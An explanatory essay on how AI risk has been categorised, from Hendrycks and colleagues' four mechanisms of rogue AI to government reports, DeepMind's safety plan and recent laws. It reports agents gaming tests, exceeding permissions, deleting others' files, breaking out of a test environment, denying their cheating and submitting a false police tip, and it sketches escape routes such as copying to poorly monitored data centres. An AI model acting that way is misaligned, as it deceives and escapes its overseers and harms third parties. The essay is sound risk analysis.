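The idea of a rogue AI was long familiar from science fiction when Yoshua Bengio, one of the computer scientists whose work led to modern AI, defined it in May 2023 as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (Bengio, 2023) argues that machines with human-level intelligence are possible, and that being digital would give them advantages that take them beyond people. It also argues that nobody knows how to choose safe goals for them, and that even if somebody did, others could still build dangerous ones. Its scenarios range from people who want to commit genocide to unintended misalignment.

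The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #8* summarized the essay, including a contrast between tools such as toasters, which people use for their own ends, and AI systems that receive a goal and work out for themselves how to reach it. Hendrycks and colleagues drew the same contrast, also using a toaster as the example. They defined rogue AIs as systems that pursue goals against human interests, and considered them the only one of the four sources of risk unique to AI. Nuclear power and biology also involve malicious users, rivals and careless managers. They admitted that the mechanisms behind rogue AI were more speculative, and described four of them.

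**Proxy gaming** is close to what Amodei and colleagues had called reward hacking. Designers often cannot measure what they want, so they give a system a measurable substitute, or proxy, and the system satisfies the proxy without doing what they wanted. People do this too. In 1902 French officials in Hanoi paid a reward for each rat's tail, and residents began cutting off the tails and letting the rats go. The best-known AI example dates from 2016, when OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players also scored points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a place where it could hit the same three targets repeatedly, and it beat the normal score without finishing the race, even though its boat crashed into others and caught fire.

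Other proxies have done damage. American health-care software used the cost of patients' past care to estimate how ill they were. Less money had been spent on black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so the software selected fewer than half as many black patients for extra help as it should have. Hendrycks and colleagues feared that a far more powerful system would pursue a flawed goal to an extreme, without regard for human life.

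Much better evidence than a boat game now comes from Gray Swan, a security company that tests how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists the results under "loss of control", one of its four catastrophic risk areas. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a news report on the same test, adds figures of 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

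These figures cover more than proxy gaming. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Gray Swan counts both tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. Amodei and colleagues would have called this a negative side effect.

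Hendrycks and colleagues expected more intelligent systems to be better at gaming their proxies. Gray Swan measured how often models cheat, not how well they do it. Two of the most capable public models are among those that cheat least, so greater ability does not have to mean more cheating. But a test can count only the cheating that its designers detect, and the most skilful cheating would be the hardest to detect. Cheating can also affect systems outside the test. In July 2026, according to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

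**Goal drift** happens when a system starts with acceptable goals and ends up with others. People first want money for what it buys, and some come to want it for its own sake. Hendrycks and colleagues thought an AI system could similarly come to want a certain condition for its own sake, such as having more resources, if that condition regularly accompanied its rewards. They also thought agents might imitate one another until a whole population had moved away from its original aims. They called this the most speculative part of their account.

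Imitation, at least, is now easy to produce. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI agent swarms*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Agents rarely cheated when working alone, but 94 per cent did so after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34 per cent did so even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. On a new problem with no examples to copy, 70 per cent of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, against 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record. This shows that a habit can spread and persist, but not that the agents' goals changed, since they may only have learned what their team accepts.

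**Power-seeking** is the danger that had worried Bostrom and Yudkowsky, of a system that protects itself and gathers resources whatever its goal. Stuart Russell's example is a machine sent to fetch coffee, which cannot fetch it if it no longer exists. Hendrycks and colleagues also cited agents that OpenAI trained to play hide and seek. They learned to build shelters from nearby objects, though they earned rewards only for staying hidden. Learning to use a tool in a game is a modest kind of power, and the agents had no people to resist. The main argument therefore rests on three premises, which Hendrycks and colleagues considered plausible but not certain:

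1. People will have strong incentives to build powerful AI agents.
2. It is probably harder to build agents that people control perfectly than agents they control imperfectly, and the second kind may still look attractive to deploy, partly because of competition.
3. Some of these imperfectly controlled agents will deliberately seek power over people.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside concluded that AI *could* disempower humanity. The premises do not show that it would, because an agent can seek power and fail. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, on whose work this part of the paper draws heavily, treats success as a separate premise. One reason to doubt that premise is that people would by then have other powerful AI systems to help defend them. Hendrycks and colleagues described how a rogue system might still win. It could copy itself to poorly monitored data centres, steal money, or offer weapons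 to one country in return for protection from the rest. It might not need to fight if people had already handed over control of their economy.

**Deception** would make the other three harder to notice. Trainers reward the answers they believe to be right, so a system that knows better than its trainers can get more reward by telling them what they want to hear. A robot hand had already learned to hover between a camera and a ball so that it seemed to be grasping it. A more serious case is the "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well while people can still correct it and changes once they cannot. In the paper's story, a company tests a new model and retrains it whenever it fails. The model learns to pass the tests, and the company takes this for success. By the time the model acts on its real goal of self-preservation, so many people depend on it that shutting it down would be extremely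 disruptive. If this is possible, passing a behavioural test is weak evidence of safety, because a safe model and a deceptive one would both pass. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore wanted research into what happens inside a model.

Today's evidence concerns smaller lies, which do not require a long-term plan. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated, which the institute defines as leaving the permitted scope of a task or breaking an explicit rule. Most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

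Journalists already call such behaviour rogue. A headline for Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* applies the word to agents that took unauthorized actions online. In that usage, an agent goes rogue as soon as it exceeds its permissions, even if someone can switch it off a minute later, whereas Bengio and the three researchers meant something much worse.

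### What happened to "accident" and "structure"

Hendrycks and colleagues took rogue AI out of the old category of accidents because a rogue AI, unlike an oil spill, might resist efforts to contain it. It might, for example, hide copies of itself in case people tried to deactivate it. Accidents and rogue AI therefore need different remedies. Good management makes it less likely that several safeguards will fail together by chance, but an intelligent opponent can look for gaps in them.

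The rest of the old category also became clearer. The Uber crash, which fitted "accident" awkwardly, is a straightforward organizational failure.

"Structure" changed more, from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's way of looking at any risk to one category of four, which mainly covers competition. That category keeps some of their concern with how AI changes relations between states, such as the point that rapidly changing weapons make it harder for states to judge who would win a war. Other structural harms moved to different categories. Concentration of power, for example, is now under malicious use, although it could begin with officials who sincerely want to keep dangerous technology away from terrorists.

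### One disaster, several sources

Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out that their categories interact. In their example, a company racing others to develop AI spends less on information security, its model leaks, and someone with malicious intent uses it to do harm. The race increases an organizational risk, which makes malicious use more likely.

The paper's conclusion calls the four sources "proximate causes", meaning those closest to the harm, but in this chain only the malicious use fits that description. The race is the most distant cause, the kind Zwetsloot and Dafoe had told people to look for. Asking where to break the chain is more useful than asking which of the three sources the disaster "really" belongs to. Regulation that binds every company would address the race, better security would address the leak, and biosecurity would limit what the thief can do with the model. Security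 might be the cheapest of these for a single company to improve, but the next company might skimp on it too under the same competitive pressure.

The categories can also overlap in a single case, without one risk leading to another. A month after OpenAI released GPT-4, an open-source project bypassed its safety filters and turned it into an agent called ChaosGPT, with instructions to destroy humanity. It looked up nuclear weapons and posted on Twitter, but was far too weak to do more. Hendrycks and colleagues discussed it under malicious use, but described it as a deliberately created rogue AI. Both labels fit, because a person intended the harm and, if a stronger version had escaped, nobody, including that person, might have been able to stop it. The system followed its user's instructions but acted against OpenAI's intentions, so whether it counts as misaligned depends on whose aims matter.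 Restricting access to the model could prevent the release of such an agent, but after a release people would need the off switch from the fourth row of the table.

"Malicious" doesn't fit everyone in the first row either. Hendrycks and colleagues included people who might free an AI system because they believe it deserves rights or see AI as humanity's rightful successor, and some of these people would mean no harm.

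### Does a broad meaning dilute "AI risk"?

The Center for AI Safety had organized the statement on extinction that scientists and executives signed in May 2023, but its researchers argued against working on extinction alone. Earlier efforts had mostly been targeted measures, such as technical research on control, and they thought it was time for broad ones. Disinformation, cyberattacks, automation and the concentration of power already do harm, and each could grow into a catastrophe from which humanity would not recover. Tolerating the smaller harms would get people used to them. Society was also increasingly willing to deal with many kinds of AI risk, which made broad measures practical. Bengio (2023), in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, similarly wrote of "a spectrum of harms and risks".

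Some people who had used "AI risk" in its original sense saw this as a loss. To them, "AI safety" had once suggested the danger of extinction, but it had already come to include biased software and rude chatbots. "Alignment" had broadened in the same way. By 2023, the deliberately clumsy phrase "AI notkilleveryoneism", usually credited to Yudkowsky, was circulating as a name that nobody could stretch to cover anything milder.

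Their objection is partly practical. Time, money and political attention are limited, and a company that makes its chatbot more polite can say that it is reducing AI risk while doing nothing about control. Hendrycks and colleagues warned of such "safetywashing". They also accepted that rogue AI is unlike the other sources, because it resists correction and needs more technical work. Showing that a harm *could* contribute to extinction does not show how much it would, and almost any social problem might meet that standard. Bengio mentioned critics with the opposite view, who complained that talk of extinction drew attention away from harms already under way.

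The four-source scheme partly answers the objection because it keeps rogue AI as a separate category. Whether that is enough depends on what one expects to go wrong. If developers could learn to control advanced AI but competition will leave them too little time, then work on AI races is work on preventing extinction, even narrowly defined. If nobody has any idea how to control advanced AI, slowing the race only postpones the problem, and every researcher who moves from control to disinformation leaves fewer people trying to solve it.

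## The categories in official reports, company plans and law, 2023 to 2026

The UK government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, and decided to focus on two kinds of risk from the most advanced, or "frontier", AI systems. These were misuse, such as help with a biological attack or a cyberattack, and loss of control over advanced systems. The government added that it did not mean to play down wider risks to society.

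*Frontier AI*, the UK government's discussion paper for the summit, sorts risks into societal harms, misuse and loss of control. The wider risks come under societal harms, which include lost jobs, biased decisions and a public that can no longer tell what is true. False information counts as misuse when someone spreads it to deceive, as in a disinformation campaign, but as a societal harm when someone in good faith repeats a claim that a chatbot made up.

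"Loss of control" is a different sort of heading, because it names an outcome and leaves the cause open. The paper describes two ways it could happen. People may hand over more and more decisions because AI is cheaper or competitors are doing it, until taking control back would mean giving up too much. Or AI systems may actively seek influence, which would require both a disposition to do so and the ability to overcome people's countermeasures. That disposition could come from goals that nobody intended, or from misuse, such as a terrorist giving a system the goal of preserving itself.

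The UK government's paper lists competition between developers as a "cross-cutting risk factor" rather than one of the three kinds of risk, because it could make several risks worse. The other factors it lists include missing safety standards and the concentration of the market in a few companies. The paper compares AI developers to companies that emit carbon, much as Krueger had. Treating competition as a background factor is closer to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural perspective than the four-source scheme was, since that scheme made the AI race a category. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly divides risk into misuse, misalignment and systemic risk, and treats races, corporate indifference and accidents as conditions that amplify all three, although "accident" had once been a kind of risk that covered half the field.

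### The International AI Safety Reports

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific assessment chaired by Yoshua Bengio. The first edition, by 96 experts, appeared in January 2025, and the second (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) in February 2026. Both editions divide risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which come from the widespread deployment of AI.

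| | UK paper, 2023 | Report, 2025 | Report, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate harm | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, disinformation | Fake content that harms individuals, manipulation of public opinion, cyberattacks, biological and chemical attacks | Criminal use of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons |
| Malfunctions | No such heading | Unreliability, bias, loss of control | Unreliability, loss of control |
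| Societal or systemic harm | A degraded information environment, disruption of work, bias | Disruption of work, unequal access to AI research, market concentration and single points of failure, environmental damage, loss of privacy, copyright infringement | Disruption of work, risks to human autonomy |
| Place of loss of control | Its own heading | Under malfunctions | Under malfunctions |

Loss of control fits under malfunctions when a system resists being switched off. When people gradually hand decisions over to AI, it fits the definition of a systemic risk better, because every system may do exactly what its buyers want and the harm would come from many organizations adopting AI at once.

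Bias has moved too. It was a societal harm in 2023 and a malfunction in 2025. The UK paper contains an argument for the change, which is that a biased model behaves in a way its developers did not intend, so bias can be seen as an alignment problem. Market concentration went from a risk factor to a systemic risk, and then lost its section in the 2026 edition. (In a foreword, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw still lists concentration of power among the impacts under review.)

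The list of systemic risks shrank because Bengio and colleagues narrowed the second edition to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They explained that careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a United Nations scientific panel would be looking at broader concerns. The new edition dropped bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. This brings it closer to the Bletchley agenda and partly satisfies people who feared that a broad meaning would dilute "AI risk". But the report now selects risks by how advanced the technology is, rather than by what causes the harm. The 2026 edition lists only two systemic risks, but its omission of the other five does not mean they have gone away.

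### Whose malfunction?

"Malfunction" covers most of what "accident" used to cover, and it drew an objection much like the one Krueger had made to "accident" two years earlier. Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology works in system safety, a branch of engineering that has dealt with hazards in software-controlled systems for decades. A week after the first edition appeared, Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, criticized its statement that malfunctions can cause serious harm "even when users have no intention to cause harm". Dobbe asked whose intentions matter. An ordinary user cannot be expected to spot a flaw in a model, but once a flaw is known, the developer can foresee the harm. Describing the harm as unintended may then shift responsibility onto the person least able to prevent it.

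Dobbe's more basic objection was that the 2025 edition defined the system that malfunctions too narrowly, as one or more models plus other software, such as filters and an interface. In system safety, the system also includes the people who operate it, the rules they follow and the setting they work in. Safety is a property of this whole system, while engineers can measure reliability in a single component. Dobbe gave the example of facial recognition software, which can work perfectly and still do grave harm when someone uses it to persecute a minority. Dobbe's other example was aviation, where weather forecasts are often wrong but flying remains safe because pilots get fresh measurements and train for sudden changes.

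The Uber crash supports this view, because investigators looking only for the malfunction would have examined the car's software and missed the failings of the company and the state.

Dobbe concluded that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, because engineers work out safety requirements from a particular use and a general-purpose model has no particular use. For hospitals or power stations, it may be better to build something simpler. The argument is strongest in such places, where the setting is known and a failure could do serious harm. It is weaker for misuse, because a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen is dangerous almost anywhere that strangers can reach it, and testing the model alone would reveal a good deal about that danger.

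Dobbe also complained that the first edition did not explain how its writers had chosen the risks or how complete the lists were. The second edition kept the three categories, though Bengio and colleagues thanked Dobbe as an informal reviewer, along with Allan Dafoe, Dan Hendrycks and Jess Whittlestone, all of whom had worked on rival ways of thinking about the subject.

### Google DeepMind's four areas

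An AI company needs categories to decide what its researchers should work on. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, April 2025) described how Google DeepMind planned to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning harm large enough to significantly damage humanity. It grouped risks by the measures that would reduce them.

| Area | What happens | Main driver | Place in the plan |
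|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user intentionally gets the AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary | Central |
| Misalignment | The AI system knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent | The AI is an adversary | Central |
| Mistakes | The AI system causes harm without realizing it | The world is complicated | Out of scope |
| Structural risks | Many people, organizations or AI systems interact harmfully, and none of them is at fault | Incentives and culture | Out of scope |

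To prevent misuse, Shah and colleagues proposed testing whether a model has dangerous abilities and, if so, keeping them from people who would exploit them. Developers can train the model to refuse harmful requests, limit who may use it, monitor for suspicious use and protect it from theft. To address misalignment, developers first try to train a model without bad goals, which requires good supervision even where the model's knowledge exceeds that of its supervisors. In case that fails, they also restrict the model's access and monitor it constantly, as they would an employee who might be a spy. Both plans use monitoring and access limits, but the first applies them to users and the second to the model.

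The scheme splits the old category of accidents into mistakes and misalignment, according to what the AI system knows. An AI agent running a power grid makes a mistake if it overloads a line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance. When a system convinces its human checkers with answers it knows are wrong, the scheme calls that misalignment.

Shah and colleagues admitted that they were using "know" in a very broad sense. It covers a model with a learned bias that acts as a kind of instinct, and a model that training has led to believe, honestly, that its developer is wrong and a harmful act is good. A model can therefore be misaligned without hiding anything, which is useful because deception alone would be too narrow a target for a safety plan. But this broad sense also makes misalignment harder to distinguish from mistakes, because an observer may be unable to tell an instinct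 from a gap in knowledge.

The paper defines a harm as structural if changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it. This is close to the test that Dafoe, one of the paper's 30 authors, proposed with Zwetsloot in 2019. Shah and colleagues gave two reasons for leaving such harms out of the plan. Structural risks are a much bigger group, and each may need its own remedy. They are also much harder for a developer to address, because they often require new norms or institutions.

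Both reasons are sensible for a technical research plan. A laboratory cannot write a treaty, and Shah and colleagues said technical work was only half of what was needed. They hoped it would also help governments, since a developer that can align a model to any target could align it to a regulator's loosely worded standard. However, a developer also competes in the race, and this affects the plan itself. Shah and colleagues thought it plausible that powerful AI would arrive by 2030, so they favoured methods that could be added quickly to existing training methods. They passed over some approaches with stronger theoretical guarantees because those might not be ready in time.

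They left out mistakes because they thought ordinary safety engineering works when nobody is trying to defeat it. They expected testing, gradual release and automatic checks on an AI system's actions to make severe harm from mistakes much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment. As evidence, they noted that human mistakes hardly ever cause harm on that scale, though they conceded that this is partly because the scale is so large. Hendrycks and colleagues were less confident, because they regarded accidents in complex systems as inevitable.

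Shah and colleagues also postponed part of what "AI risk" originally meant. They designed their plan for systems that match or exceed the top 1 per cent of skilled adults at a wide range of mental tasks, and left goal drift and any new dangers specific to superintelligence for later.

They said that the four areas are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to smuggle out a copy of it. That would be both misalignment and misuse, and they would apply the remedies for both. Misuse and misalignment are both defined as going against the developer's intent, so neither covers a government that builds an AI system to oppress its own citizens and succeeds. Critch and Russell had made that case a separate type, state weaponization. It is understandable that a company did not plan for its own bad intentions, but a public authority would have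 to plan for such a case.

### Two laws and another meaning of "systemic"

A law needs a boundary that courts and regulators can apply, and size is easier to measure than cause. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, regulates developers of frontier models. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. That is a much lower threshold than the devastation Hendrycks and colleagues had in mind. The incident must also involve the model in one of three ways:

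- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Help with weapons is misuse, and evading control is the beginning of rogue AI. A crime that an AI agent commits without supervision can be either, depending on whether a criminal deployed the agent or it was pursuing aims of its own. The difference doesn't matter here, so investigators don't have to establish which happened, something they might be unable to do. They may still face a similar question, because murder and theft depend partly on what the culprit knew or wanted, and it is unclear how a court would apply that to a model.

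The definition mostly excludes mistakes and structural harms. The power-grid agent in DeepMind's example could black out a region and cause billions of dollars of damage without committing a crime or escaping anyone's control. Structural harms such as mass unemployment and the slow concentration of power do not happen in a single incident.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses "systemic risk" in a different sense from the International AI Safety Report. Under the Act, a systemic risk is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and can spread at scale through the businesses that build on them. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition applies whether or not anyone intended the harm.

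The difference is clear in the Code of Practice of July 2025, which explains how companies can comply with the Act. It names four systemic risks that every company signing its safety chapter must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The International AI Safety Report classes loss of control as a malfunction and puts the other three mainly under malicious use. It calls none of the four systemic, and its clearest systemic risk, job losses, is not on the Code's list. Companies must also look for further systemic risks, such as those to public health and fundamental rights, so the European list, unlike California's, is open-ended. A company could still work thoroughly on all four named risks, say it had addressed "systemic risk", and have done nothing about the problems the Report calls systemic.

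### A false tip to the police

A small incident in 2026 shows how much the choice of scheme can matter. On 18 July, Anthropic was testing its model Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in the tip form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. It wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the site had given no description. The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators.

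Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, groups the incidents the company found by what the model did. One of the four groups covers cases where the model submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have. Anthropic judged that the incidents had minimal real-world effects.

Under the International AI Safety Report's categories, the false tip is a malfunction. It was not malicious use, because nobody at Anthropic wanted to mislead the police, and a single form is not a consequence of widespread deployment. Dobbe's question about whose intentions count is easy to answer here, because the developer and the user were the same company.

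DeepMind's scheme classifies the incident by what the model knew. It was misalignment if the model knew that the form was real and that Anthropic would not want it to invent a witness, and a mistake if the model was producing plausible text for a sample task and did not register that real detectives might read it. The message fits both explanations. The model had certainly not been standing in a Philadelphia street, but the false claim does not show whether it understood what the message would do. The instructions do not settle the matter either, because they prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out forms. Under the broad sense of "know", a learned habit of completing every task regardless of the consequences would count as misalignment, though from outside it would look the same as ignorance.

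The remedy depends on whether the model understood the situation. If it did not, it needs better information or a check on its actions before they take effect. If it understood and went ahead, its training has produced the wrong priorities, and better information would not help. Calling the incident a malfunction is easier but less useful to an engineer. Anthropic acted on both possibilities. It changed the model's training and turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

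Neither law's definition would cover the incident, since nobody was hurt and little was damaged. The organizational category of Hendrycks and colleagues might fit it best. People at Anthropic had allowed a model to act on randomly chosen live websites, under instructions that did not rule out using forms, and the police heard nothing about it until 7 October. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticized the company for that delay, which was a human failure whatever information the model had.
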